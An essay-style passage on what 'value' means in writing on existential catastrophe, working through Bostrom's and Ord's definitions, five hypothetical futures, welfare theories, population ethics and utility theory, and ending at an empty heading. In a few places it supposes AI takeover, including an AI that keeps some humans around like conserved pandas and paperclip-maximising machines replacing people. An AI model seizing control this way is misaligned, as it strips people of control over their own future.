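# What "value" means in discussions of existential catastrophe, and whether it can be lost from the whole universe

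## What an existential catastrophe is said to destroy

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's future early or permanently destroys most of what that future could have been worth. Human extinction is the standard example, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow is another. Philosophers were discussing human extinction by the 1980s, and writers on the risks of new technology have used the wider category since the early 2000s. They usually explain what would be so bad about such an event by saying that value would end, vanish or shatter, but they use "value" in more than one sense, sometimes within a single essay.

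In *Anybody Out There?*, an essay about alien life, Kahane (2016) wrote that if everything living on Earth died out, "this might be the end of all value in the universe". The "might" allows for the possibility of aliens. The phrase can be read to mean that everything good would be gone. Earlier in the essay, though, Kahane distinguishes the suffering and death in a nuclear war from a further loss, that of future achievements and of billions of people who will never live. Near the end, Kahane also asks whether things can have any value beyond what humans confer on them. If they can't, the end of all value would just be the end of the people who confer it, which is a rather different claim from the loss of everything good.

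It is harder to tell what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, means by "value". In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He describes "human value" as having many dimensions, such as our dislike of endless repetition, and warns that losing just one of them could be enough: "A single blow and all value shatters." "Value" here could mean a set of human concerns or the goodness of the future. Yudkowsky thinks that losing one would bring about the loss of the other, and only towards the end of the essay does he distinguish the concerns as they exist physically in our brains from the worthwhile universe that they are about.

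Recent writing is loose in the same way. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes an existential catastrophe as "a near-total loss of value this century", though most of that value would have come into existence long after this century. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligent AI, worry that "joy itself perishes out of the universe". They then restrict this to the part of the universe that Earth can reach, since no disaster here could affect more than a few billion galaxies. Even within that region, the end of joy would be the end of value only if nothing else were good, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe.

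### Value, values and axiology

Value, in the singular, is how good something is. Values are what a person, group or machine cares about, whether or not those things are good. A society that approves of slavery has values, and so does an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky's "human value" mostly refers to values in this sense, and "of worth" refers to value.

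Some philosophers think that value ultimately depends on someone's values. MacAskill often writes as though there were objective facts about what is good, but he offers a translation for readers who doubt that there are. Where a believer in such facts speaks of the correct moral view, the doubter can speak of "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". Even on this translation, value can differ from a person's current values, because what they care about today might change after that reflection.

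Axiology is the theory of which outcomes are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value theory* (2008) describes it as chiefly concerned with what things are good and how good they are. The entry also distinguishes several uses of "good." Something can be good for a person, which is normally a claim about that person's welfare. It can be good of its kind, as a sharp knife is a good knife. Or it can be good simpliciter, meaning good without qualification. A galaxy full of well-made paperclips contains many good paperclips, but it doesn't follow that the galaxy is good simpliciter or good for anyone.

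Someone adding up the damage from a catastrophe should count only final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Philosophers also call this "intrinsic value", which Zimmerman (2002), in *Intrinsic vs. extrinsic value*, explains as the worth of something "in itself". Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, notes a strict version of that idea, which tests a state of affairs by imagining a universe that contains it and nothing else, and asking whether that universe would be good. Money is good because of what it buys, which Hurka calls instrumental goodness, "goodness as a means to something else that is good". If the banks vanish along with everyone who could have used them, the lost usefulness of the banks is no extra loss on top of the lost lives.

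It isn't always obvious which things have final value, that is, value for their own sake. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagines an event that reduces biodiversity but has no other significant effect on humans or any other being that matters morally. Whether anything bad has happened then depends entirely on whether biodiversity has final value.

### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

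Nick Bostrom gave the subject its name. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 paper has a longer version, which more people now use. In that version an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, is briefer: existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". (The risk is the chance that the catastrophe will happen. Writers often use the one term for both, as Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out.)

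In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) regards Bostrom's 2013 definition and Ord's as essentially equivalent. Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". Neither author ties the concept to the species *Homo sapiens*.

The 2013 definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. If it has realised a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe runs down, Bostrom counts that as a success. The definition also includes "desirable", which is more troublesome because Bostrom doesn't explain what it covers. In the 2002 paper, the word appeared only in one of the four categories of disaster, the "shriek", in which our greatly altered descendants achieve an extremely narrow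 band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom admitted there that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

Bostrom deliberately leaves open which outcomes are good, since moral philosophers disagree about this and "our present understanding of axiology might well be confused". If so, the sensible thing to protect is our ability to find out what is good and then act on it, and a word like "potential" leaves room for that. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, there would still be an existential risk, because the future we chose might look like the best one possible and turn out to be dismally flawed. Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, likewise chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential, or how much of it a catastrophe must destroy.

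Bostrom uses "desirable" in a moral sense, not to mean whatever a particular agent desires. In the 2013 paper, he mentions that one could measure a loss with a utility function, a numerical representation of an agent's preferences, and says this may suit someone advising a particular decision maker. He instead uses "an ethically warranted assignment of value to various possible outcomes", but his definition doesn't specify a moral theory for assigning that value.

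Two people can therefore accept the same definition and disagree about which events fall under it. They will agree that extinction does, because Bostrom specifies it in purely descriptive terms, but they may disagree about whether it is bad. In 2002 Bostrom held that humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. The 2013 paper drops this condition. It counts every premature extinction, even one that some theories of value would judge fairly benign, and does not require an event to be bad overall. I think the later definition is cleaner, but it makes "this would be an existential catastrophe" and "this would be terrible" separate claims.

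### Five futures

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, each with a welfare of 5. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for that person. (What makes a life go well is a separate dispute.) One of these futures follows:

| Future | What happens | Later lives | Welfare of each |
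| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | Humans and their descendants live on | 1,000 billion | 10 |
| Extinction | No one lives after the catastrophe | none | – |
| Unfeeling Machines | Machines without experience fill space with paperclips | none | – |
| Happy Successors | Conscious artificial beings with no human interests replace us | 1,000 billion | 10 |
| Lasting Misery | People live on in terrible conditions | 1,000 billion | −5 |

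### Four meanings of "loss of value"

In the simplest sense, a catastrophe could destroy value by destroying valuable beings and objects. In Extinction, people die, and paintings and languages may be lost too. A library fire destroys value in the same sense. The table doesn't include this loss because the first 100 billion lives have a welfare of 5 in every row, regardless of how the last of them end.

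Writers on existential risk usually mean a larger loss, that of good things that would have existed and now never will. Extinction has 1,000 billion fewer lives at welfare 10 than Flourishing. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second cuts off the rest of human history. A billion people at a time, for the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, comes to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. None of these people would ever exist to miss anything, and there is less agreement about why their absence would be bad, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing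 Continued Human Survival*.

Another thought is that no one would be left who values anything. Unfeeling Machines illustrates this. Yudkowsky describes a machine that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, and remarks that a universe without a witness "might as well not be". *Losing the Future* similarly describes stars enclosed in shells that harvest their energy while "nobody and nothing is happy about this". One could object that such a future lacks happiness, which is a good thing, or that nothing in it could be good at all without anyone to care. Suppose the machines leave one art museum standing. Some value survives there if paintings can be good with no one to look at them, but if value requires a valuer, it disappeared when the last person died, even though the paintings are intact. It is also unclear whether the machines value paperclips or merely produce them.

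Values can also stop guiding the future while the beings in it do very well, as in Happy Successors. The 2002 paper includes a slow disaster of this general kind, the "whimper", in which civilisation evolves towards "the complete disappearance of the things we value". This could happen if evolution erodes our core values. But a change of values isn't always a loss of value. Societies that stopped approving of slavery lost one of their values and became better. Preserving values can also be bad, and MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, worry about bad ones becoming effectively permanent.

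Yudkowsky emphasizes human morals but would still welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures no human could share. *Value is Fragile* argues that such a galaxy won't come about unless something with the right values works to produce it. So a defender of that essay could consistently call Happy Successors a good but improbable future, though whether it was good would depend on what the successors were like. Yudkowsky and Soares say, for example, that galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain capable of pleasure would probably be a tragedy compared with the more varied future we could have had.

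### Which of the five are losses?

Whether an event is an existential catastrophe doesn't depend simply on whether our species survives. MacAskill and Assadi count as an existential catastrophe a future of almost no value in which AI has taken over and keeps some humans around, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Greaves argues that the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the replacements are intelligent and sentient. Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI without feelings might not be one, if the AI then created many beings whose lives went well.

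Unfeeling Machines contains no such beings. It is close to Bostrom's example of a "flawed realization" of humanity's potential, a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, with arguably no one there who matters morally. Ord mentions a version in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, failing to notice how much less valuable the result is. If these judgements are right, the question is whether the paperclips make Unfeeling Machines any better or worse than Extinction, since they are the only difference between the two.

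Happy Successors is harder to classify under the definitions. The successors may well count as intelligent life originating from Earth, in which case there has been no extinction in the relevant sense. But Bostrom's examples of flawed realization include a future with vast numbers of very happy minds and "some other crucial ingredient" missing. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will see no loss compared with Flourishing, while someone who gives final value to human art or friendship may see a large one.

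The language of loss fits Lasting Misery worst. Many people exist in that scenario, and they care about things, including their own suffering. MacAskill's "zero-value" label suits an empty universe better than this one, which is worse than empty on most views. Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Extinction might be an example if the alternative were Lasting Misery.

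## Human welfare and the moral value of a future

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life deserve a 10 in the table of five futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides their answers into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories.

### What makes a life go well

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. In the simplest version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, all that matters about a pleasure is how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, the beings in Happy Successors do as well as the people in Flourishing, provided they feel as good, even if they enjoy things that no human would. Unfeeling Machines contains neither pleasure nor pain. Lasting Misery may contain some pleasure, but each life contains more pain than pleasure.

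One old worry about simple hedonism is that it treats all pleasures alike. If Bentham is right, an oyster's life, with only faint pleasures, would be better than eighty years of fulfilling human life if it lasted long enough. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality, so that no quantity of the oyster's pleasures could match those of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that Mill is then valuing something other than pleasantness and is no longer a hedonist.

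The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Someone plugged into it might believe they were writing a great novel. If everyone in Flourishing spent their lives on such machines, a hedonist would have no reason to lower the 10s. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hedonists do best to admit the pull of this intuition and then explain it away. People who care about real novels and real friends tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so the intuition is useful even if it is false.

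Desire theorists can explain the intuition more simply. They think a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, and the novelist on the machine wanted to write a novel, not just to feel like someone writing one. But people can want odd things. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all the options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that counting grass would be the best life for the mathematician.

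A desire theory could also change two rows of the table. Some philosophers think that a being could have preferences without any conscious experience, and that this might be enough for it to matter morally. If the paperclip machines are like that, a universe full of paperclips would satisfy their preferences, and it's wrong to say that Unfeeling Machines contains no later lives with welfare. The Extinction row might change as well, because many people want humanity to outlast them. If desires about what happens after one's death count, extinction would make these people's lives go slightly worse in retrospect. Some desire theorists avoid this conclusion by counting only desires about one's own life.

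Objective list theorists say that other things are good for us too, such as knowledge and friendship. Some of them, called perfectionists, say these goods are on the list because they develop human nature. List theorists would need to know much more about Happy Successors before rating it. A hedonist might give a 10 to beings who were always contented but never learned anything or cared about each other, while a list theorist might give them a 3. Perhaps knowledge and friendship aren't good for beings with a very different nature, but most philosophers of welfare think one theory should cover everyone whose life can go well or badly.

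The table stipulates a welfare level for each life, so the three theories agree about which of its futures has the most welfare, leaving aside the two complications about desires. The theories do disagree about which real futures would match the table's rows.

### Whose welfare counts

Moral value, the goodness of an outcome judged impartially, takes in everyone who matters morally, not only humans. Mogensen stresses that the question of whether humanity's survival is good is not only about whether it is good for humans. Many philosophers think that a being matters morally if and only if it can feel good or bad. Others think consciousness is enough, even without such feelings, and a few include living things that have no minds. Philosophers also disagree about whether a mouse's pain counts for as much as an equally intense human pain.

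If we count animals, the "none" in the Extinction row is unrealistic. A genetically engineered disease that killed every human would probably not kill off most other species, because diseases spread less easily between distantly related animals. Animals could then live on Earth until the brightening sun boiled the seas away, one to two billion years from now. So to compare Flourishing with Extinction, we need to know how animals' lives go and what people do to them.

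People's effect on animals looks bad at first. In 2007 American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat, and many people who have studied the conditions think these birds would have been better off never existing. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, partly because the birds have enough food and water and only about 5% die before slaughter. Populations of wild land vertebrates have also fallen by an average of 28% in forty years. Whether that is a loss of welfare depends on whether the missing animals would have had good lives. Some biologists and philosophers think most wild animals don't, since in many species most of the young die soon after birth.

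Greaves mentions that some people favour early human extinction for the sake of other species, a conclusion they reach simply by adding up well-being across species. But she thinks that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and that no other species on Earth has a realistic chance of settling space. If our descendants could make vast numbers of good lives possible elsewhere, the harm we do to animals here might be a small part of the total. How large a part depends on predictions that nobody can make with much confidence.

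Artificial minds make the predictions harder still. Software is easy to copy, and a mind that didn't evolve might be capable of far more joy or misery than any animal. Mogensen mostly leaves such minds out because it is so hard to reason about what they would be like. That is sensible for a survey, but they could affect the future's total value more than anything else.

### Adding up lives

A population axiology turns the welfare of individuals into the value of an outcome, even when the outcomes have different numbers of people in them. Write w<sub>i</sub> for the lifetime welfare of person i and N for the number of people who ever live. The total view measures an outcome by adding up welfare:

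V = Σ w<sub>i</sub>

The average view divides that sum by the number of people:

V = (Σ w<sub>i</sub>) / N

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding:

V = Σ (w<sub>i</sub> − c)

With c = 0, this is the total view. With c = 4, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above 4.

The total and critical-level figures below leave out the first 100 billion lives, since those add the same amount to every row. The average has to include them. In Flourishing, 100 billion lives at welfare 5 and 1,000 billion at welfare 10 give a total of 10,500 billion, or an average of about 9.5 across 1,100 billion people.

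| Future | Total view, later lives (billions) | Average view, all lives | Critical level of 4, later lives (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing | 10,000 | 9.5 | 6,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Unfeeling Machines | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Happy Successors | 10,000 | 9.5 | 6,000 |
| Lasting Misery | −5,000 | −4.1 | −9,000 |

The futures rank in the same order on all three views, but only because the example has no mediocre future. Suppose the 1,000 billion later people had lives at 3. On the total view, this future would still be better than Extinction, by 3,000 billion. On the average view, Extinction would be better, because the average would drop from 5 to about 3.2. Extinction would also be better on the critical-level view, by 1,000 billion. Whether a decent but unexciting future is better than Extinction therefore depends on which view is right.

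Each view has well-known problems. The total view implies that, for any number of wonderful lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton similarly objects that a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia. For example, a dreary future with 20,000 billion people at a welfare of 1 would have twice the total welfare of Flourishing.

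A total utilitarian could avoid this by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for simple pleasures, and comparing populations' totals on the second score only when their totals on the first are tied. No number of lives with only simple pleasures could then outweigh a population with higher goods. Mogensen notes that this could also answer the argument about chickens. If the best human lives are good enough on the first score, no number of lives that are only slightly bad on the second could outweigh them. This answer assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's life is only slightly bad, which is open to question.

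Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they imply that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. If the level is high enough to avoid that conclusion, most wild animals probably fall below it, so the world would be better without them even if they enjoy their lives. The short-lived copies of human minds in the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a digital economy, some of which would exist for a few minutes to do a single task, might also fall below it. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, also objects that these views have "sadistic" implications. With a level of 4, adding ten people at 3 makes the world worse by 10, while adding one person at −5 makes it worse by only 9, so it would be better to create the one miserable person than the ten mildly happy ones.

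The average view seems to go wrong where existing lives are terrible. If everyone so far had a welfare of −10, adding people at −9 would raise the average and count as an improvement. Most population ethicists find that absurd. Mogensen and some colleagues found that people without philosophical training tended to call such additions bad when asked in the abstract, but to approve of them when comparing concrete populations. The view also makes the value of our future depend on creatures we can't affect. If the average includes wild animals that lived long ago, and their lives were mostly bad, a human future with welfare slightly below zero might count as a gain. The average would also have to include any inhabitants of other planets.

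Variable value views behave like the total view when there are few people and more like the average view as the population grows. With a large enough background population, they agree closely with the average view, so they share some of its problems with distant creatures.

### People who never exist

All three calculations treat a missing happy life as a reason to rank one future below another. Many people doubt that it is one.

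With roughly 8 billion people alive now, the first of Parfit's two nuclear wars, which kills 99% of people, would kill about 7.92 billion. The second, which kills everyone, would kill 80 million more. If we count only these deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit judged the second step to be worse, which makes sense in terms of lost lives only if the 10<sup>16</sup> people who could still live on Earth count as well. Bostrom assumes that they do, and that a good life has the same value whether the person already exists or would exist only later. On that assumption, the second step would mean the loss of more than a million times as many lives as the first.

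A common reply is that an outcome can't be worse if it isn't worse for anyone. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. The people who would have lived in Flourishing don't exist in Extinction, so nobody there has missed out. A person-affecting view can still condemn a war that kills everyone, since it is terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of the other 10<sup>16</sup> lives doesn't make the war any worse. On this view, it might be hard to find anything wrong with humanity dying out because everybody freely decided not to have children.

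Defenders of survival have tried to find someone whom extinction would make worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, look for victims among the dead. They argue that earlier generations gave up lives and livelihoods for posterity, and that choosing extinction would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. That gives a person-affecting reason to keep humanity going even if everyone alive agrees to stop. But the reason doesn't seem to grow with the number of future people, so it can't support Parfit's claim that the gap between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is enormous because of everything still to come.

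Person-affecting views also have trouble with Lasting Misery. If never existing can't be worse for a happy person, it is hard to see how it could be better for a miserable one. Creating 1,000 billion miserable people would then be no worse than creating nobody, which hardly anyone believes.

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) questions Parfit's comparison. He argues that humanity will die out sooner or later, and that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when. He thinks our reasons for wanting people to come after us are personal, much like the reasons for wanting children. We would like successors who remember us and carry on our work. These reasons can be a central part of a good life, but they don't obviously extend to people a million years from now. Someone who accepts the total view will object that Lenman overlooks the fact that a later extinction means more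 people get to live. His argument will persuade only those who already doubt that adding good lives makes the world better.

#### The asymmetry

Most people who doubt that adding a life worth living makes an outcome better still think it would be bad to create someone who will suffer terribly. The procreation asymmetry is the view that, other things being equal, adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

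At first, the asymmetry seems to imply that extinction now would be better than even a very good future. Such a future will include a few people with dreadful lives, as the philosopher Nils Holtug pointed out, and under the asymmetry their misery counts against having a future while everyone else's happiness counts for nothing.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails. "Neither better nor worse" can't mean "exactly as good". If it did, adding a person with welfare 5 would be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same person with welfare 6. The two additions would then be equally good, although the second is plainly better for that person. So defenders of the asymmetry should say that an outcome with an extra happy person is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as the outcome without them.

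Now take three outcomes:

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5 | does not exist |
| Q | 5 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

R is better than Q, since it has the same people, more welfare and no inequality. The asymmetry implies that Q isn't worse than P. So R isn't worse than P, because if it were, Q would be worse still. Yet R differs from P only in a loss for Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral one together make a change that isn't bad. The economist and philosopher John Broome, who came up with this kind of case, calls such neutrality "greedy", since it can swallow up bad things.

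Broome took greediness to be a reason for rejecting the neutrality of happy lives. But anyone who keeps the asymmetry has to accept greediness, and so can't use Holtug's argument, which assumes that adding a few miserable lives and many neutral ones must make things worse overall. Mogensen confirms that the asymmetry requires greediness, using a case that adds one miserable life and one happy one. In this case, Afryea is at 5 throughout. Adding Beom-seok at −1 and Csaba at 5 is better than adding them both at 1, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. But adding both at 1 is neutral, so adding them at −1 and 5 can't make things worse than adding nobody.

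Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose that in a fourth outcome Afryea is at 6 and Beom-seok is at 1. That is worse than both being at 5, which is no better than P. So the fourth outcome isn't better than P, even though Afryea has gained something and Beom-seok has a life worth living. In the same way, the neutrality of all the extra lives might cancel out the good that survival brings. The asymmetry doesn't imply that we should go extinct, but it makes it surprisingly hard to say that we shouldn't.

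### When suffering counts for more

Other theories do favour extinction outright. Negative utilitarianism, in its simplest form, says that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness it contains. Suppose that each life in Flourishing reaches 10 by having 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. The later lives then contain 2,000 billion units of suffering, and Extinction contains none, so Extinction is better on this view.

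The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian would apparently have to praise someone who used a weapon to kill everybody instantly and painlessly. As Mogensen points out, killing only the humans might not reduce suffering, since animals would remain, possibly suffering in greater numbers. Smart also mentioned animals, and the objection is stronger if the weapon destroys everything that can feel. Few philosophers today accept negative utilitarianism, but many accept a milder version of the idea behind it, that suffering calls for a response in a way that missing pleasure doesn't.

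The effect of a milder version depends on where it adds the extra weight. Prioritarians give more weight to the welfare of people who are badly off, so a life at −5 makes the world worse by more than a life at 5 makes it better. This doesn't change the comparison between Flourishing and Extinction, because nobody in Flourishing has a life below zero. Giving more weight to the suffering within each life does make Flourishing less valuable. But each life contains 12 units of good and 2 of bad, so a unit of suffering would have to count more than six times as much as a unit of happiness before Flourishing became worse than an empty future.

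David Benatar argues that it is always a harm to come into existence, and he does so without giving pain extra weight. He thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Every life contains some pain, so every life has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no advantage. Mogensen replies that this again assumes that bad plus neutral must be bad. Benatar allows that a painless life of mild pleasure would be no worse than never existing. But most of us would prefer a life of great happiness with a little pain at the end to that mild life. If the happier life is better than the mild one, then it is no worse than never existing either.

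A more practical argument for extinction appeals to risk. Suffering on Earth has a limit because the sun will eventually end all life here, but humans might spread it to other planets or to vast numbers of artificial minds. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcomes might accept Extinction to make Lasting Misery impossible, even if they thought Flourishing was more likely.

Defenders of survival can answer that most lives seem worth living to the people who live them. In one international survey, 83.6% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy, though Benatar thinks that people exaggerate how well their lives go. Ord adds that humans are the only beings that we know of who can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so our disappearance would leave nobody trying to make the world better. Animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. This is a good reply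 only if our descendants would help, and our treatment of chickens gives little reason to think that they would. Parfit, who thought about the question for decades, wrote in 2011 that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", which Mogensen notes is a much weaker claim than that they will.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

So far we have assumed welfarism, the view that the value of a future depends only on the welfare of the beings in it. Many people think that other things of value would also be lost if humanity ended, such as knowledge, art or humanity itself. If they're right, extinction could be bad even if the absence of happy future lives is no loss.

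Perfectionists about value, as opposed to welfare, think that excellence in the arts, sciences and other pursuits is good even when it doesn't make anyone's life go better for them. Parfit thought this also counted against extinction, since the highest achievements might still be to come. But Mogensen argues that excellence doesn't add up as welfare does. By the end of 1979, Francis Ford Coppola had made two *Godfather* films, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now*, and his career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired then. His later films contain achievements, but they lower the overall standard of his work. If human history works like that, a long and comfortable decline could be worse than an early end. If the people in Flourishing were happy but never did anything remarkable, it might be worse than Extinction in this one respect.

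Concern for equality can also count in favour of extinction. On one simple measure, an outcome gets worse with every pair of people whose welfare differs through no fault of their own. In Flourishing, each of the 1,000 billion later people is better off than each of the first 100 billion, which creates a huge number of unequal pairs that Extinction avoids. Few egalitarians would conclude that we should die out, because they value other things too, and some of them count equal pairs as a positive good. Still, the example shows that adding goods other than welfare won't automatically make survival look better.

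The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that seems to offer a better reason to care about humanity's survival. He observed that we "exhibit a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something better. Most people wouldn't let someone destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Johann Frick applies this idea to humanity, which he thinks has final value because of its unusual capacities for thought, feeling and moral concern. Valuing such a thing properly includes wanting it to continue. This explains why many people care a great deal about humanity's survival without caring whether the population is 8 billion or 16 billion.

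In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argues that we have strong reasons to want the chain of generations to continue in good conditions, and that these reasons come from our existing attachments rather than from a moral duty to promote the good. For instance, we love humanity, and we value things like singing and friendship that would vanish along with it. He had earlier imagined a doomsday scenario in which you live out a normal life but know that the Earth will be destroyed shortly after your death. In a passage that appears in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he claims that the prospect of humanity's disappearance would do more than the prospect of our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about other things.

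Greaves is not convinced that this gives us a new reason. In a review of the 2018 book, she says that reasons based on love and valuing mainly describe how we care about future people, and leave open why we should. If the reason is that our own lives are more worthwhile when others follow us, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on that when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. And if future people matter to us because we recognise that they matter, Scheffler has returned to the broadly utilitarian account he wanted to avoid. Scheffler could fairly reply that most of our reasons for valuing particular things also end with the fact that we care about them, and that nobody demands a further argument for loving a friend. But that reply would explain only why humanity's end would be terrible to us, which is a separate claim from the world being worse.

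Frick's view is closer to a claim about which worlds are better. Mogensen sees no obstacle to ranking outcomes partly by how long valuable things last, but he doubts that humanity is one of those things. Nozick wrote that since the Holocaust it would no longer "be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Conservatives also have reason to be ambivalent about humanity, since we have been destroying other species and ecosystems that they may think worth keeping. Frick's view faces a technical problem too, because he accepts the asymmetry, and the value of humanity's survival is the sort of good that greedy neutrality could cancel out.

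Fanciullo argues more generally against any view that adds a value for humanity on top of the value of welfare. Suppose 1,000 billion future people will each have a welfare level of either 1 or −1. If 499 billion are at 1 and 501 billion are at −1, total welfare is −2 billion. If humanity's continued existence is worth the equivalent of 5 billion, this future is better than extinction, even though most of its people have lives not worth living. One could say that humanity's existence has value only when total welfare is positive, but then improving a single life could add an enormous value, which seems arbitrary.

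Someone who values humanity could reasonably accept the first result when the welfare total is so close to zero. It is harder to say how much misery humanity's survival can outweigh, and defenders of these views have left that open. Frick does say that the reason to ensure our survival would probably be outweighed or cancelled if future lives weren't worth living. Cancelling differs from outweighing because it makes humanity's value conditional on something else. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds that conditional views have advantages over views on which humanity is valuable outright, but ends with a challenge that conditional views still have to meet.

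Happy Successors shows how much depends on what these philosophers want to preserve. Judged by welfare, it scores the same as Flourishing on all three population axiologies. For a conservative it may still be a disaster, because something valuable has been lost and a replacement of equal value doesn't make up for that. Yet the survival of the species may not be what conservatives want either. Frick imagines generations of humans who each start from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. *‘Humanity’* notes that he thinks the species would survive in this case while much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Artificial successors who read our books and continued our sciences might preserve more of it than those humans would, but those in Happy Successors have no human interests, so they would preserve very little.

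## Utility functions and what they measure

The numbers in the five futures are levels of welfare on a scale with a meaningful zero. A utility function also assigns numbers to futures, and writers on AI often use one to describe what a machine is trying to bring about. But those numbers come from an agent's preferences, and working out what they measure, if anything, takes some care.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

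Anyone who can rank their options can also number them, giving higher numbers to the ones they like better. An agent that likes C best and A least could number A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, or as 1, 2 and 1,000. These numbers show only the order, which isn't enough for choosing under uncertainty. For example, whether to give up B for an even chance of A or C depends on how much better C is than B and how much worse A is.

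Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got the missing information from preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, including a single certain outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to every agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether rationality demands this. A sensible person might be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

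Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is that people who break this rule can lose money without gaining anything. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C, will then pay to get A back, leaving them with what they had at the start and less money.

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B to that agent. In Demski's summary of the axioms, there is always "a probability which hits any point between two gambles". This rules out agents who would refuse even a tiny chance of a particular disaster, whatever the prize. It also rules out the two-score version of the total view, on which no quantity of simple pleasure makes up for even the smallest loss of higher goods.

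Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers, for example, a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result either way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

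EU = Σ p<sub>k</sub> u(o<sub>k</sub>)

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of outcome o<sub>k</sub>. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything. It only has to prefer things in a pattern that fits the formula. The function is also nearly unique, because any other function that fits the same preferences in this way has the form

u′ = au + b

with a greater than zero. Changing b moves the zero, and changing a alters the size of the unit. Nothing else about the numbers is open to choice.

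### A paperclip machine's three scales

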